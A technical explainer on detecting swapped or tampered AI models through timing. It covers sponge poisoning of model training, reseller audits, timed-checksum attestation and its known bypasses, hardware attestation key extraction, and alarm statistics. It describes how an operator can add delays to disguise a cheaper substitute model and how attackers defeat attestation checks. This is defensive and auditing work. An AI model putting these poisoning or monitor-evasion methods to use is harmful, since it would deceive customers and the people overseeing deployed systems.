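Some attackers alter a model to make it slow. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues introduced this attack as "sponge poisoning" in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022). A poisoned model takes more energy and time to run on every input, not just on specially crafted inputs called sponge examples.

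The attack targets a shortcut in some specialized chips. Many of the intermediate values in a neural network, called activations, are zero, and these chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An attacker who controls the training, for example because a company has outsourced it, adds a second goal to the usual one of making accurate predictions:

training loss = prediction error − λ × (approximate number of nonzero activations)

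Training minimizes the loss, so the model learns to produce more nonzero activations while remaining accurate. The constant λ sets the weight of the loss term that rewards nonzero activations. The attacker needs to apply this term to only a fraction of the training examples.

The poisoned model is slower and uses more energy on a chip that skips zeros, but its timing barely changes on hardware that performs every multiplication. Hasan and colleagues extended the work to small models for wearable sensors in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025), where the attack drained batteries faster and lengthened response times. Pruning, which removes less important parts of a model, made the models more resistant.

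A baseline recorded after a swapped or altered model is installed would reflect that model's timing, so the operator needs reference timings from a clean model with the same architecture on the same hardware.

### The argument for timing as evidence

The case for using timing to detect a swapped model rests on four premises:

1. Each model has a stable timing pattern.
2. Swapping the model changes the pattern.
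3. Nothing else changes it in the same way.
4. The operator cannot imitate the original pattern.

A customer can conclude from a changed timing pattern that the operator swapped the model only if they know that the original pattern was stable and that nothing else could have changed it. To conclude from an unchanged pattern that the model is genuine, they need to know instead that a swap would have visibly changed the timing and that the operator could not have disguised the change.

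### How stable the patterns are

The best evidence for stable timing patterns comes from *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025). The study first tested 16 small open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on one computer with a consumer GPU. It then tested them with the answers sent over a local network, and over the internet from Qatar to Sweden. The table shows the average gap and its standard deviation, in milliseconds, for five of the models. The network columns give the gaps between packets.

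| Model | Same computer | Local network | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 2.9 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 5.7 | 57 ± 101 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 6.2 ± 0.6 | 6.4 ± 5.0 | 125 ± 187 |
| Mistral (7B) | 6.3 ± 0.6 | 6.6 ± 5.5 | 115 ± 187 |
| Ministral (8B) | 8.6 ± 0.6 | 8.7 ± 5.4 | 115 ± 159 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 9.9 ± 0.7 | 10.3 ± 6.9 | 176 ± 306 |

On the same computer, the gaps were very regular and generally grew with the size of the model. Running the models on the CPU instead of the GPU made the gaps roughly ten times as long. The pattern therefore depends on both the model and the hardware, so a customer has to measure it again after an upgrade.

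The internet connection made the gaps between packets 13 to 21 times as long, probably because many packets carried a whole group of tokens. A constant network delay can't be the cause, because it shifts every packet equally and leaves the gaps unchanged. The connection also changed how the models ranked by speed. Ministral was 39% slower than Llama 2 on the same computer, but its packets arrived at slightly shorter intervals over the internet.

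Simple averages were therefore of little use at a distance, so the researchers trained a neural network on 36 features calculated from the timing and size of packets. They applied it to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, using the companies' chat websites. The training data covered about 50 minutes of traffic per model.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (how often the classifier was right when it named a model) and recall (the share of that model's samples it found). The score was 85% on traffic from a different day, 74% on traffic recorded in Sweden after training in Qatar, and 71% on traffic sent through a VPN with a server in Germany. Random guessing among ten models would score about 10%.

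These results show that the traffic contains a lot of information about the model, but not all of it comes from the model's speed. The features include packet sizes, which depend on how a website formats and groups its text. Most of the classifier's errors were between models from the same company, so it may partly have learned to recognize the company's servers. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examines what eavesdroppers can learn from encrypted traffic, and similarly has difficulty separating the time a model needs per token from the effects of servers and packets.

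The tests also lasted only days, and the classifier had to choose from the ten models it was trained to recognize. A customer who suspects a swap may face an unknown substitute on unknown hardware. Alhazbi and colleagues present their method as a way to expose dishonest resellers, but they connected to the companies' own websites, so they didn't test how a reseller's servers would affect the timing pattern.

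### Swaps that barely change the timing

Different models can run at almost the same speed. Llama 2 and Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters, differed by less than 0.1 milliseconds per token on the same computer. A 3-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite took slightly longer per token than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, so a smaller model is not always faster.

A rough calculation shows how much data a customer needs to distinguish two models by their average gap. If the gaps are independent and the customer wants the difference to be three times its standard error, the number of gaps required from each model is:

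n ≈ 9 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations and d is the difference between the averages. Over the internet, about 150 gaps would be enough to distinguish the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from its 2-billion-parameter version. To distinguish Llama 2 from Mistral on the local network, the customer would need more than 15,000. A busy minute slows many tokens in a row, so real gaps are not independent and the true numbers are higher.

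An operator can also substitute a model for only some of the requests. If 10% of requests go to a model that is twice as fast, average TPOT falls by just 5% and the median hardly moves. The customer might still see a second, smaller peak in a histogram of per-request TPOT, but only if the two speeds differ by more than the normal variation.

Timing is least useful for detecting substitutes that closely resemble the original model. The previous release of a model, for example, often has the same size and structure as the current one, so it runs at about the same speed. Timing reveals some information about structure, and *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) uses it as an auxiliary signal to infer a hidden model's architecture. But timing can't distinguish two sets of weights that share the same architecture.

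### Other reasons for a change

Two recent audits let us compare timing with other evidence of substitution. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied resellers that offer unofficial access to commercial models. They identified 17 resellers, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three resellers, which they call A, E and H.

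The researchers identified the models with LLMmap, which sends a set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (each endpoint is one model at one reseller) matched a different model from the one advertised. The researchers also measured latency on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the standard deviation of latency for three models as a multiple of the official service's.

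| Advertised model | Reseller | Closest match | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-pro | A | Gemini-2.5-pro | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | E | Gemini-2.5-pro | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | H | Gemini-2.5-pro | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | A | GLM-4-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | E | GLM-4-9B | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | H | GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A | DeepSeek-Chat | 3.0 | 2.1 |
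| DeepSeek-Reasoner | E | DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | H | DeepSeek-Chat | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Gemini-2.5-pro matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but its latency on AIME varied 2.5 to 4.7 times as much there as on the official service. Answer length doesn't explain this, because token counts varied only 0.4 to 1.2 times as much. Queues, failed attempts or changing routes are more likely causes.

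By contrast, GPT-5's answers at A and E looked most like those of GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, but its latency spread stayed under twice the official value. At A, latency and answer length on AIME both varied much less than on the official service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that low variation in length could come from a limit that cuts answers short. A customer who looked only for erratic response times would have missed the possible swap.

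Suppose a customer had flagged any of the 24 endpoints whose spread was more than twice the official one on either set of questions. Based on the paper's combined tables, this rule would have flagged 6 of the 11 endpoints that matched a different model and 6 of the 13 that matched the advertised one, which is hardly better than chance.

The results also differ by model family. None of the nine GPT endpoints would have triggered the alarm, although five matched a different model. Eight of the nine Gemini endpoints would have triggered it, although only two did not match. The alarm would have been right for all six DeepSeek endpoints. But the two that matched both belonged to reseller E, and the four that didn't belonged to A and H, so the difference may come from the resellers' servers and not from the models.

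The fingerprints can also be wrong. In tests on endpoints whose models were known, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest samples and missed 5% of substitutions. The GPT-5 endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official service on AIME, and a 9-billion-parameter model would probably have done much worse. If those endpoints were really running GPT-5 or something close to it, the error was in the fingerprint rather than the timing. The latency comparison also uses only the spread, so the average speed could have changed without affecting these ratios.

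*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports the other audit. A gateway gives customers access to models from several companies through a single interface. The audit tool, GateScope, sends a fixed set of questions and uses features such as correctness, the number of reasoning steps and formatting to assess whether each answer came from the advertised model. It also records how long each request takes.

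The researchers tested ten gateways and partly hid the gateways' names. The table below combines their identification results for gpt-4o, an OpenAI model, with the coefficient of variation (CV) of latency on math problems. The paper reports the two separately.

| Service | Answers matched to gpt-4o | CV of latency |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 98% | 0.63 |
| o\*er | 93% | 0.92 |
| a\*ix | 88% | 0.25 |
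| a\*yi | 62% | 0.68 |
| b\*ie | 47% | 1.10 |

Gateway o\*er had erratic latency but nearly always seemed to serve the right model. More than a third of gateway a\*yi's answers failed to match, yet its CV was close to the official one. The two signals agree only for b\*ie. Across all ten gateways, fewer matching answers correlated moderately with a higher CV (a rank correlation of about 0.5).

GateScope repeats a failed request up to 15 times and measures its duration from the first attempt to the final result, including the pauses between attempts. A gateway that often rejects requests therefore appears to have erratic latency even if the model runs at a steady speed. Retries probably affected the measurements of official services too, since one official GPT-5 request took 1,695 seconds although the timeout was 900 seconds.

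The latency figures are also strangely regular. On mathematics, o\*er's minimum, median, 90th percentile, 99th percentile and maximum are all 1.73 times the official values. For b\*ie, the factor is 2.24 throughout. Independent measurements would be unlikely to match this closely. Multiplying every duration by the same number would leave the CV unchanged, but the reported CV rises from 0.63 to 0.92 and 1.10. The cause is unclear, so the latency results deserve less weight than the identification results.

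Caching can also cause differences in TTFT. In GateScope's test conversations with gpt-4o, the official service reported 49% of prompt tokens as cached, compared with 0 to 35% at the gateways. Less caching could lengthen the gateways' TTFT even with the same model. Lin and colleagues also list server load, routing and network conditions as possible causes, and treat latency as supporting, not direct, evidence of a swap.

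A strict threshold would cause more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues advise customers to test a reseller in at least three sessions and avoid it if the coefficient of variation (CV) of latency exceeds 0.15. GateScope measured CVs between 0.35 and 0.67 for the official gpt-4o service, depending on the type of question. A customer who applied the 0.15 limit to individual requests would therefore reject OpenAI's own service.

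### Imitating the original model

Alhazbi and colleagues assume that a dishonest reseller can't disguise its timing, because random delays would worsen the service and raise suspicion. This is reasonable in their scenario, where the reseller claims to offer its own model but secretly forwards requests to a well-known commercial one, so any delay adds to the real model's response time.

The assumption is much weaker when an operator replaces a slow model with a faster one. If the original needs 35 milliseconds per token and the substitute needs 10, the operator can wait 25 milliseconds before sending each token. Customers already expect 35 milliseconds, so the service seems no worse. The operator can make the imitation more convincing by recording the gaps between the original model's tokens and reproducing them.

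The operator can slow a cheap model to the expected speed by processing more requests in each batch, which raises TPOT and lowers the cost of each answer. TTFT is just as easy to adjust, since the server can always delay the first token.

A server can imitate a slower model by delaying tokens, but it can't send a token before computing it. An operator therefore can't hide a slower substitute model, or a slow extra filter, without buying faster hardware. Timed checksum challenges, covered in the next section, depend on this limit. But the main reason to swap a model is to save money, and cheaper models are usually faster, so the operator can hide the swap by adding delay.

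### Audits that examine the answers

Checking a model's output gives more specific evidence than timing does. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting operators that replace a model on only some requests. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model's weights but no special access to the service.

The auditor sends a batch of prompts and then feeds each answer through the local copy. At every token, the copy gives the probability of each possible next token. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high values. For each answer, the auditor compares the total surprisal with the amount the model's own probabilities predict:

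z = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) / expected standard deviation

An answer from the advertised model should usually have a z near 0. An answer from a different model often contains words that the advertised model would rarely choose, which raises its z.

Honest operators also use different settings, such as temperature, which can change z for the whole batch. The method therefore finds the temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero and counts the answers that still have a z above 3. It compares this count with the counts from the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. In the main tests, the method flagged a service if the count for 200 answers exceeded a cutoff, which ranged from 5 to 8 depending on the model and the type of request.

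Mei and colleagues tested 26 apparently honest endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. To measure detection, they mixed answers from other models into answers from the local copy. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers substituted, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests, and the median detection rate was 99%. Models from a different family were the easiest to detect.

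The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. When Qwen3.6-27B from one provider replaced 10% of the answers, the method detected it 33% of the time with short answers and 69% with longer ones. With longer answers from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even when the substitute produced a quarter of the answers. Timing is unlikely to catch the swaps this method misses, because the two releases have the same number of parameters.

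The method also often missed heavy compression. With short answers, it flagged endpoints with four-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits. With longer answers, it never flagged the Qwen endpoints and flagged the Gemma ones in 2% to 53% of audits. Another endpoint openly added its own instructions to every prompt. Its operator had not swapped the model, but the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

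A larger restriction is that the method requires a copy of the weights, so a customer can't use it to check a closed model such as GPT-5 or Gemini. Tools such as LLMmap avoid this problem by comparing a reseller's answers with those from the official service, but Mei and colleagues cite research showing that operators can fake output fingerprints too.

A matching fingerprint also doesn't guarantee the same quality. In the reseller audit, Gemini-2.5-flash matched at all three resellers, but it scored about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 84% on the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers used the real model but turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money.

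### A cheap reason to look closer

Timing could reveal changes that checks of a model's output miss. A model that reasons less writes fewer tokens, so its total time should fall even though its fingerprint still matches. An answer-based audit may miss four-bit compression, which should lower time per output token (TPOT). An extra network hop can raise time to first token (TTFT) without changing the answer.

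Timing is also easy to collect, because software can record it for every request the customer already makes. An API-TAIL audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU, which is reasonable for an occasional check but too much to repeat every few requests. A customer can monitor timing continuously and run the audit when the timing changes.

Suppose the median TPOT for similar requests falls overnight from 35 milliseconds to 20. The operator may have installed new GPUs, turned on speculative decoding, lost a large customer, or switched to a smaller or more heavily compressed model. The drop is a good reason to ask the operator what changed and to test the model's answers that day, but it doesn't justify an accusation by itself.

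The customer should also run audits on a regular schedule, even when the timing looks normal. A careful operator can imitate the old model's speed, and a retrained model of the same size will run at that speed anyway.

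## When timing can prove that code is untouched

Software-based attestation works because a device can't send a result before computing it. A verifier gives the device a calculation that it can finish on time only by running the original code, so a correct, on-time answer is evidence that nobody has altered the code.

### The challenge and the time limit

A typical test has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the device a random number, called the challenge, and starts a clock.
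2. The device runs a checksum routine, which reads the device's own code from memory in an order that depends on the challenge and mixes each value into a running total.
3. The device returns the final total, and the verifier stops the clock.
4. The verifier, who has a copy of the correct code, calculates what the total should be and checks both the total and the time.

An attacker can't calculate the total in advance because the challenge is unpredictable. If the attacker has changed the code, the total will almost certainly be wrong unless they keep a clean copy of the code elsewhere in memory and redirect every read to it. Redirection takes extra instructions, and the routine repeats its steps so many times that they cause a measurable delay.

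The time limit has to fall between the honest running times and the fastest possible forgery:

time limit = mean honest time + k × standard deviation

The verifier chooses k, which determines how often an honest device fails. The limit must also be well below the mean honest time plus the attacker's minimum overhead, or forgeries will pass.

In this invented example, an honest run takes 100 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 milliseconds, and forging the answer adds at least 2 milliseconds. The table assumes that honest and forged run times are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

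| Time limit | Honest runs rejected | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100.5 ms | 0.6% | 3 in 100 trillion |
| 101 ms | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 101.5 ms | 3 in 100 trillion | 0.6% |

A limit of 101 milliseconds makes both errors very rare. Real running times often include a few very slow runs, so an honest device would probably fail more often than this, but the verifier can repeat the test when that happens. Overestimating the attacker's overhead is much worse. If someone found a forgery that added only 0.5 milliseconds, more than 99% of forged answers would meet the limit.

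### SWATT and Pioneer

Arvind Seshadri and colleagues introduced SWATT in 2004 for embedded devices, the small computers inside products such as sensors. SWATT computes a checksum over the device's entire memory, which takes too long on a computer with a large memory.

In *Pioneer* (2005), Seshadri, Luk and colleagues adapted the idea to a PC. Pioneer's checksum covers only a small verification program. Once that program passes the test, it measures the target software and then starts it.

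The verifier was a second computer on the same local network, so an attacker might gain time from an unusually fast connection. The attacker could also load the code into the processor's cache beforehand. Neither advantage grows with the length of the test, whereas the cost of forgery increases with every round of the checksum. The number of rounds therefore has to satisfy:

rounds > clock speed × attacker's time advantage / extra clock cycles per round

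The processor ran at 2.8 GHz, the researchers put the attacker's greatest possible advantage at 0.2516 milliseconds, and the fastest forgery they knew added 0.6 cycles per round. With these values, the formula gives about 1.2 million rounds, but they used 2.5 million to allow for variation in network delay. A full run took just under 50 milliseconds, and a forgery would add about 0.54 milliseconds.

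The researchers tested Pioneer for two hours from each of two network locations. No forgery met the time limit, but at one location the untampered computer missed it in 5 of 60 tests. They suggested measuring the network delay immediately before each challenge.

### SAGE, a version for GPUs

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) applied timed challenges to an NVIDIA A100, a data-center GPU. The verifier runs on the same machine, inside an SGX enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor. Signals take about 500 nanoseconds to reach the GPU, so network delay hardly matters.

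A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units, and an attacker could use any idle ones to forge the checksum. SAGE's routine therefore occupies all 108 of the A100's multiprocessors and uses their registers, the fastest storage on the chip, as fully as possible. While waiting for data from memory, it performs other calculations that count toward the checksum. If the GPU passes the test, it establishes a secret key with the enclave, then checks and runs the user's program.

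Over 100 runs, the unmodified routine took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.4964 seconds. To simulate tampering, they added a single no-op to the 428 instructions in the main loop. The average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the minimum they report is 0.4966, just over the limit.

One hundred runs are too few to support the researchers' conclusion that an attacker can't add even one instruction without detection. If the altered routine's times were normally distributed and varied as much as the honest ones, about 7% of its runs would meet the time limit. Requiring three passes in a row would cut this to about 0.03% but raise the share of honest devices that fail from 0.6% to about 2%.

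A bigger problem is that this experiment left out one of SAGE's main defenses. To make copying harder, the full design rewrites some of its own instructions in every round, so an attacker who keeps two copies has to update both. The GPU couldn't load the rewritten instructions fast enough, so the routine reached only 75% of the chip's peak performance, leaving capacity that an attacker might be able to use. Adding an inner loop restored full performance, but the run then took 12.4 seconds and the CPU needed 8 to 39 minutes to calculate the expected answer. Ivanov and colleagues consider this too slow to be practical.

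SAGE also assumes that the verifier knows the exact GPU model and clock speed, and that the GPU is the fastest in the machine. The enclave, the GPU hardware and the GPU driver must be trustworthy, but an attacker may control the rest of the operating system.

### How attackers can beat the clock

Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) broke several of these schemes, demonstrating attacks on SWATT and a related family of methods on ordinary commercial sensors. One general attack compresses the legitimate code to make room for malicious code. Another uses a return-oriented rootkit, which hides malicious behavior by reusing fragments of the device's legitimate code.

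Pioneer's designers described an attack that their system couldn't stop. A processor keeps separate tables for finding instructions and data in memory, so an attacker can make the same address lead to altered code when the processor runs it and to a clean copy when the checksum reads it. The designers proposed a defense that would keep replacing the table entries, but had not built it. *Conqueror*, by Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi, adds that Pioneer doesn't consider attackers who control the hypervisor, the software layer beneath the operating system.

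Each of these attacks exploits a forgery that the designers had overlooked or failed to make slow enough, so the attacks don't refute the general principle. But they show how hard it is to know the smallest overhead an attacker can achieve.

The checksum routine must also be as fast as possible, or an attacker could write a faster version and use the time saved to forge the result. Seshadri and colleagues had no proof that theirs was optimal, and they found places where they could add instructions without slowing it down. SAGE's hand-tuned routine reached 99% of the GPU's peak performance and was about 230% faster than a version produced with NVIDIA's standard tools. However, high utilization doesn't rule out a shorter routine, because a busy chip can still be doing unnecessary work. Ivanov and colleagues cite a 2019 proposal by Gligor and Woo that has a proof, but the proof applies to a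 simplified model of a computer, and the calculation can take minutes.

A compromised device could also forward the challenge to a faster machine, in what is known as a proxy attack. Pioneer's designers suggest connecting the device directly to the verifier with a cable or configuring the network so that the device can reach no other machine. Ivanov and colleagues propose making the test so short that the trip to another machine would take too long.

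SAGE's test was far too long to stop an attacker from running it on a faster remote GPU. A GPU that was 10% faster would save about 45 milliseconds, more than enough for a round trip within a data center. If the round trip took 0.5 milliseconds, the test would have to last less than about 5.5 milliseconds to block this attack. An extra instruction would then add only about 0.04 milliseconds, so the verifier would need much more precise timing to detect it.

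### Timed challenges since SAGE

Some recent work uses timed challenges to learn about hardware rather than the code it runs. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) time how long a GPU takes to solve puzzles, run long chains of calculations or multiply large matrices. A late answer suggests that the GPU is busy with other work or that the task ran elsewhere. The researchers describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

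*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses memory timing to identify a rented GPU. Each part of the chip takes a slightly different time to reach each region of memory, and this pattern hardly changed during six hours at full load. The pattern also distinguished two GPUs perfectly, though they were different models. Such a check could help detect a proxy, but Alpay and Alpay do not try to prove that the GPU's firmware is unmodified, and they say their guarantee is not tamper-proof.

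### Attestation built into the hardware

Newer data-center GPUs can provide evidence about their software without a timed test. NVIDIA introduced this feature with the H100 generation as part of what it calls confidential computing. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacturing. The GPU signs a report about its state with a second key derived from the chip's built-in identity. Because the feature works only with a similarly protected virtual machine on the CPU, the customer checks signed evidence from both processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the GPU releases its encryption keys only after these checks succeed.

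Hardware attestation doesn't need a perfectly optimized checksum, and a busy network or a faster machine elsewhere doesn't affect its signature. The signed report can also cover more than the low-level software. *EnclaveX* (2026) adds a check of the individual application on an H200 system, which made attestation about 1% slower. Proving which model is running also requires the measured software to verify the model's weights.

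The signature is trustworthy only if the keys remain secret. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract an Intel attestation key and forged CPU attestation reports. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass the GPU check while running unprotected workloads. Intel (2025) considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its technology's protection.

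This attack is a reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on a secret in the hardware, which was one of the original arguments for SAGE. But SAGE's verifier runs in an Intel enclave, and a remote customer relies on Intel's attestation to know that the enclave is genuine. Someone with a stolen key could imitate the verifier and report any running time.

Timing may be more useful for checking where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify that their hardware is in a secure data center. A network signal can't travel faster than light, so a short round trip shows that a machine is near the computer that contacted it. In Alpay and Alpay's test, a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds put the GPU within 79 kilometers of that computer. Combining measurements from 168 locations placed it within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center. An operator who delays the reply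 only makes the machine seem farther away. A forwarded request could still mislead the customer, so the check also requires reliable evidence of which machine replied.

Timed checksums are still useful on older and consumer GPUs that lack hardware attestation. They can also test code while a system is running, and so can detect changes that a measurement taken at launch would miss.

### Why ordinary requests don't qualify

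An inference request also has a measurable running time, but it doesn't meet the conditions that make a timed checksum useful as proof. An image classifier on a reserved GPU comes closer to meeting them than an LLM does.

| Condition | Timed checksum | Typical LLM request | Image classifier on a reserved GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known amount of work | Yes, a fixed number of rounds | No, answer length and caching vary | Yes |
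| Low variance | Yes, about 0.2% of the mean in SAGE | No, queues and batches change the time | Yes |
| No faster implementation | The goal, but hard to prove | No | No |
| Exclusive use of the chip | Yes, by design | No, requests share the GPU | Yes, if the operator really reserves it |

A customer could improve an LLM test by renting a whole GPU, fixing the length of the answer and using new, uncached prompts. This would address three of the conditions, but the operator could still use a faster implementation. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, four-bit compression would leave the operator with up to three-quarters of the expected time to spare, whereas SAGE's limit allowed less than half a percent above the average. The latency of a resold model can therefore only raise suspicion.

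Ordinary answers also don't depend on every part of the code. Changing a single instruction in a checksum routine should change its result, but an altered model can answer most questions the same way as the original. A retrained version of the image classifier runs just as fast and can still label most pictures correctly.

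## Deciding when a deviation is an alarm, and of what

A timed checksum compares one running time with a limit calculated in advance. Ordinary request times vary far more, so an operator needs a rule for which deviations should raise an alarm. After an alarm, the operator has to find out whether an attack, a fault or heavy legitimate traffic caused it.

### Thresholds, median scores and running sums

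The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. The operator takes the mean and standard deviation from the baseline and raises an alarm when a measurement x is too high:

alarm if x > mean + 3 × standard deviation

Suppose an operator averages time per output token over five-minute windows, and these averages have a mean of 35 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds. A limit set three standard deviations above the mean is 41 milliseconds. If the averages follow a normal distribution, a healthy service exceeds this limit in 0.135% of windows.

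The deployed system in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), which traces failures to their causes, still uses rules this simple. It flags sudden jumps and values above the 95th percentile or below the 5th. A 95th-percentile rule flags about 5% of ordinary windows, or about 14 a day if it checks every five minutes, so it is better suited to collecting clues about a known failure than to paging an engineer.

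A few extreme values can distort both the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose the last ten TPOT averages, in milliseconds, were 33, 34, 34, 35, 35, 36, 36, 37, 90 and 95. The last two are clearly abnormal, but they inflate the standard deviation to 24, so even the slowest window is only 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) points out that no value in a sample of ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the sample's mean, so a three-sigma rule could never flag any of the ten windows it was calculated from.

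Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a score based on medians instead:

score = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the measurements and their own median. The constant makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data are normally distributed. They suggest investigating any value with a score above 3.5 or below −3.5. In the example, the median is 35.5 and the MAD is 1.5, so the two slow windows score 24.5 and 26.8. Response times usually have a long tail of slow values, which can produce false outliers. Calculating the score from the logarithm of the latency helps.

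Both rules test each measurement separately, so they can miss a small slowdown that lasts for hours. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small excesses over time:

z = (x − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

The operator raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes the sum drift back toward zero while the service is healthy. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, recommends setting k to half the shift, in standard deviations, that the operator wants to detect quickly. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5.

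If TPOT rises from 35 milliseconds to 37, a shift of one standard deviation, each window has a 2.3% chance of exceeding the fixed limit, which is still 41. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains that the average wait for an alarm is 1 divided by that chance, which here is about 44 windows, or 3.7 hours. With CUSUM, each window adds about 0.5 to the sum (the shift of 1 minus the allowance), so the sum takes roughly ten windows to reach 5. *XCHART Statement*, from the documentation for the SAS statistical software, gives an exact average of 10.38 windows, which is 52 minutes. The table compares the two rules for other shifts.

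| TPOT after the change | Average wait, fixed limit | Average wait, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 35 ms (no change) | 2.6 days | 3.2 days |
| 36 ms | 13.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 37 ms | 3.7 hours | 52 minutes |
| 39 ms | 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 41 ms | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 43 ms | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |

The first row shows how often each rule raises a false alarm. CUSUM detects small shifts much sooner than the fixed limit and raises fewer false alarms, but the fixed limit detects large shifts slightly sooner. Running both makes sense, though their false alarms then add up.

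These figures cover only slowdowns. A second sum can detect drops in TPOT, which matters because a substituted model is usually faster. With both sums running, a single endpoint produces a false alarm about every 1.6 days.

### Removing the effect of load

The waiting times in the table assume that each window is independent of the one before. Bursty traffic violates this assumption because a busy window usually follows another busy window. *Control charts*, an international standard on CUSUM methods, treats this serial dependence as a special situation. If a busy hour raises TPOT to 37 milliseconds in 12 consecutive windows, the sum rises by about 6 and triggers an alarm even though the service is healthy.

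The usual solution is to test residuals instead of raw timings. A residual is the measured time minus the time expected for the current load and token counts. Suppose the expected time per output token (TPOT) is 42 milliseconds in a busy hour and the measured value is 43. A fixed limit of 41 milliseconds would raise an alarm, even though the residual is only 1 millisecond. At night, when the expected value might be 30 milliseconds, a measured value of 37 would not raise an alarm, despite a residual of 7.

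*LatencyPrism* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that has run on thousands of accelerators for more than six months. It predicts how long each pass through the model should take from the batch size and the number of tokens in the KV cache. Simple formulas failed to predict this time because the serving engine does some of its work while the GPU is computing. The time for a pass depends on whichever takes longer, so the relationship has a bend in it. A polynomial formula explained only 6% of the variation in running time. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, explained 96%, with an average error of about 6%.

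Adding more inputs raised the predictor's accuracy to 99%, but made it rely on details of how one engine, SGLang, schedules its work. Du and colleagues chose the less accurate version because it reflects the limits of the hardware and should still work after a software update.

The monitor calculates how much longer each pass took than predicted, as a share of the measured time, and averages this over recent passes. It raises an alarm when the average exceeds either a fixed maximum or three standard deviations above the mean error in the training data, whichever is lower. It concentrates on decode, because cache hits make prefill times harder to predict.

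Like any baseline that accounts for load, this one can miss an overload attack. The monitor also deliberately leaves out scheduling time, so a growing queue doesn't affect it. An operator therefore needs separate alarms for the queue, the number of requests and the tokens per request.

Residuals can also remain correlated, for example when a GPU stays warm for an hour. The operator can replay several weeks of healthy data through the rule, count the alarms, and raise h until the number is acceptable, without relying on tables that assume independence.

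### Why most alarms are false

Even a rule with few errors can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. An operator who checks each of 50 endpoints every five minutes makes 432,000 checks in 30 days. If 0.1% of checks on healthy endpoints trigger an alarm, the operator receives about 432 false alarms. If there is also one attack, lasting an hour on one endpoint, and the rule detects it in 90% of the 12 checks during that hour, this adds about 11 true alarms, so only 2.4% of all alarms are real.

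The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm)

P(alarm) includes both true and false alarms. In this example, P(attack) is only 12 in 432,000, or 1 in 36,000, so improving the detection rate has little effect on the share of alarms that are real. Even if the rule caught the attack in every window, that share would rise only from 2.4% to 2.7%. To make half of the alarms real, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.0025%, one-fortieth of its current value.

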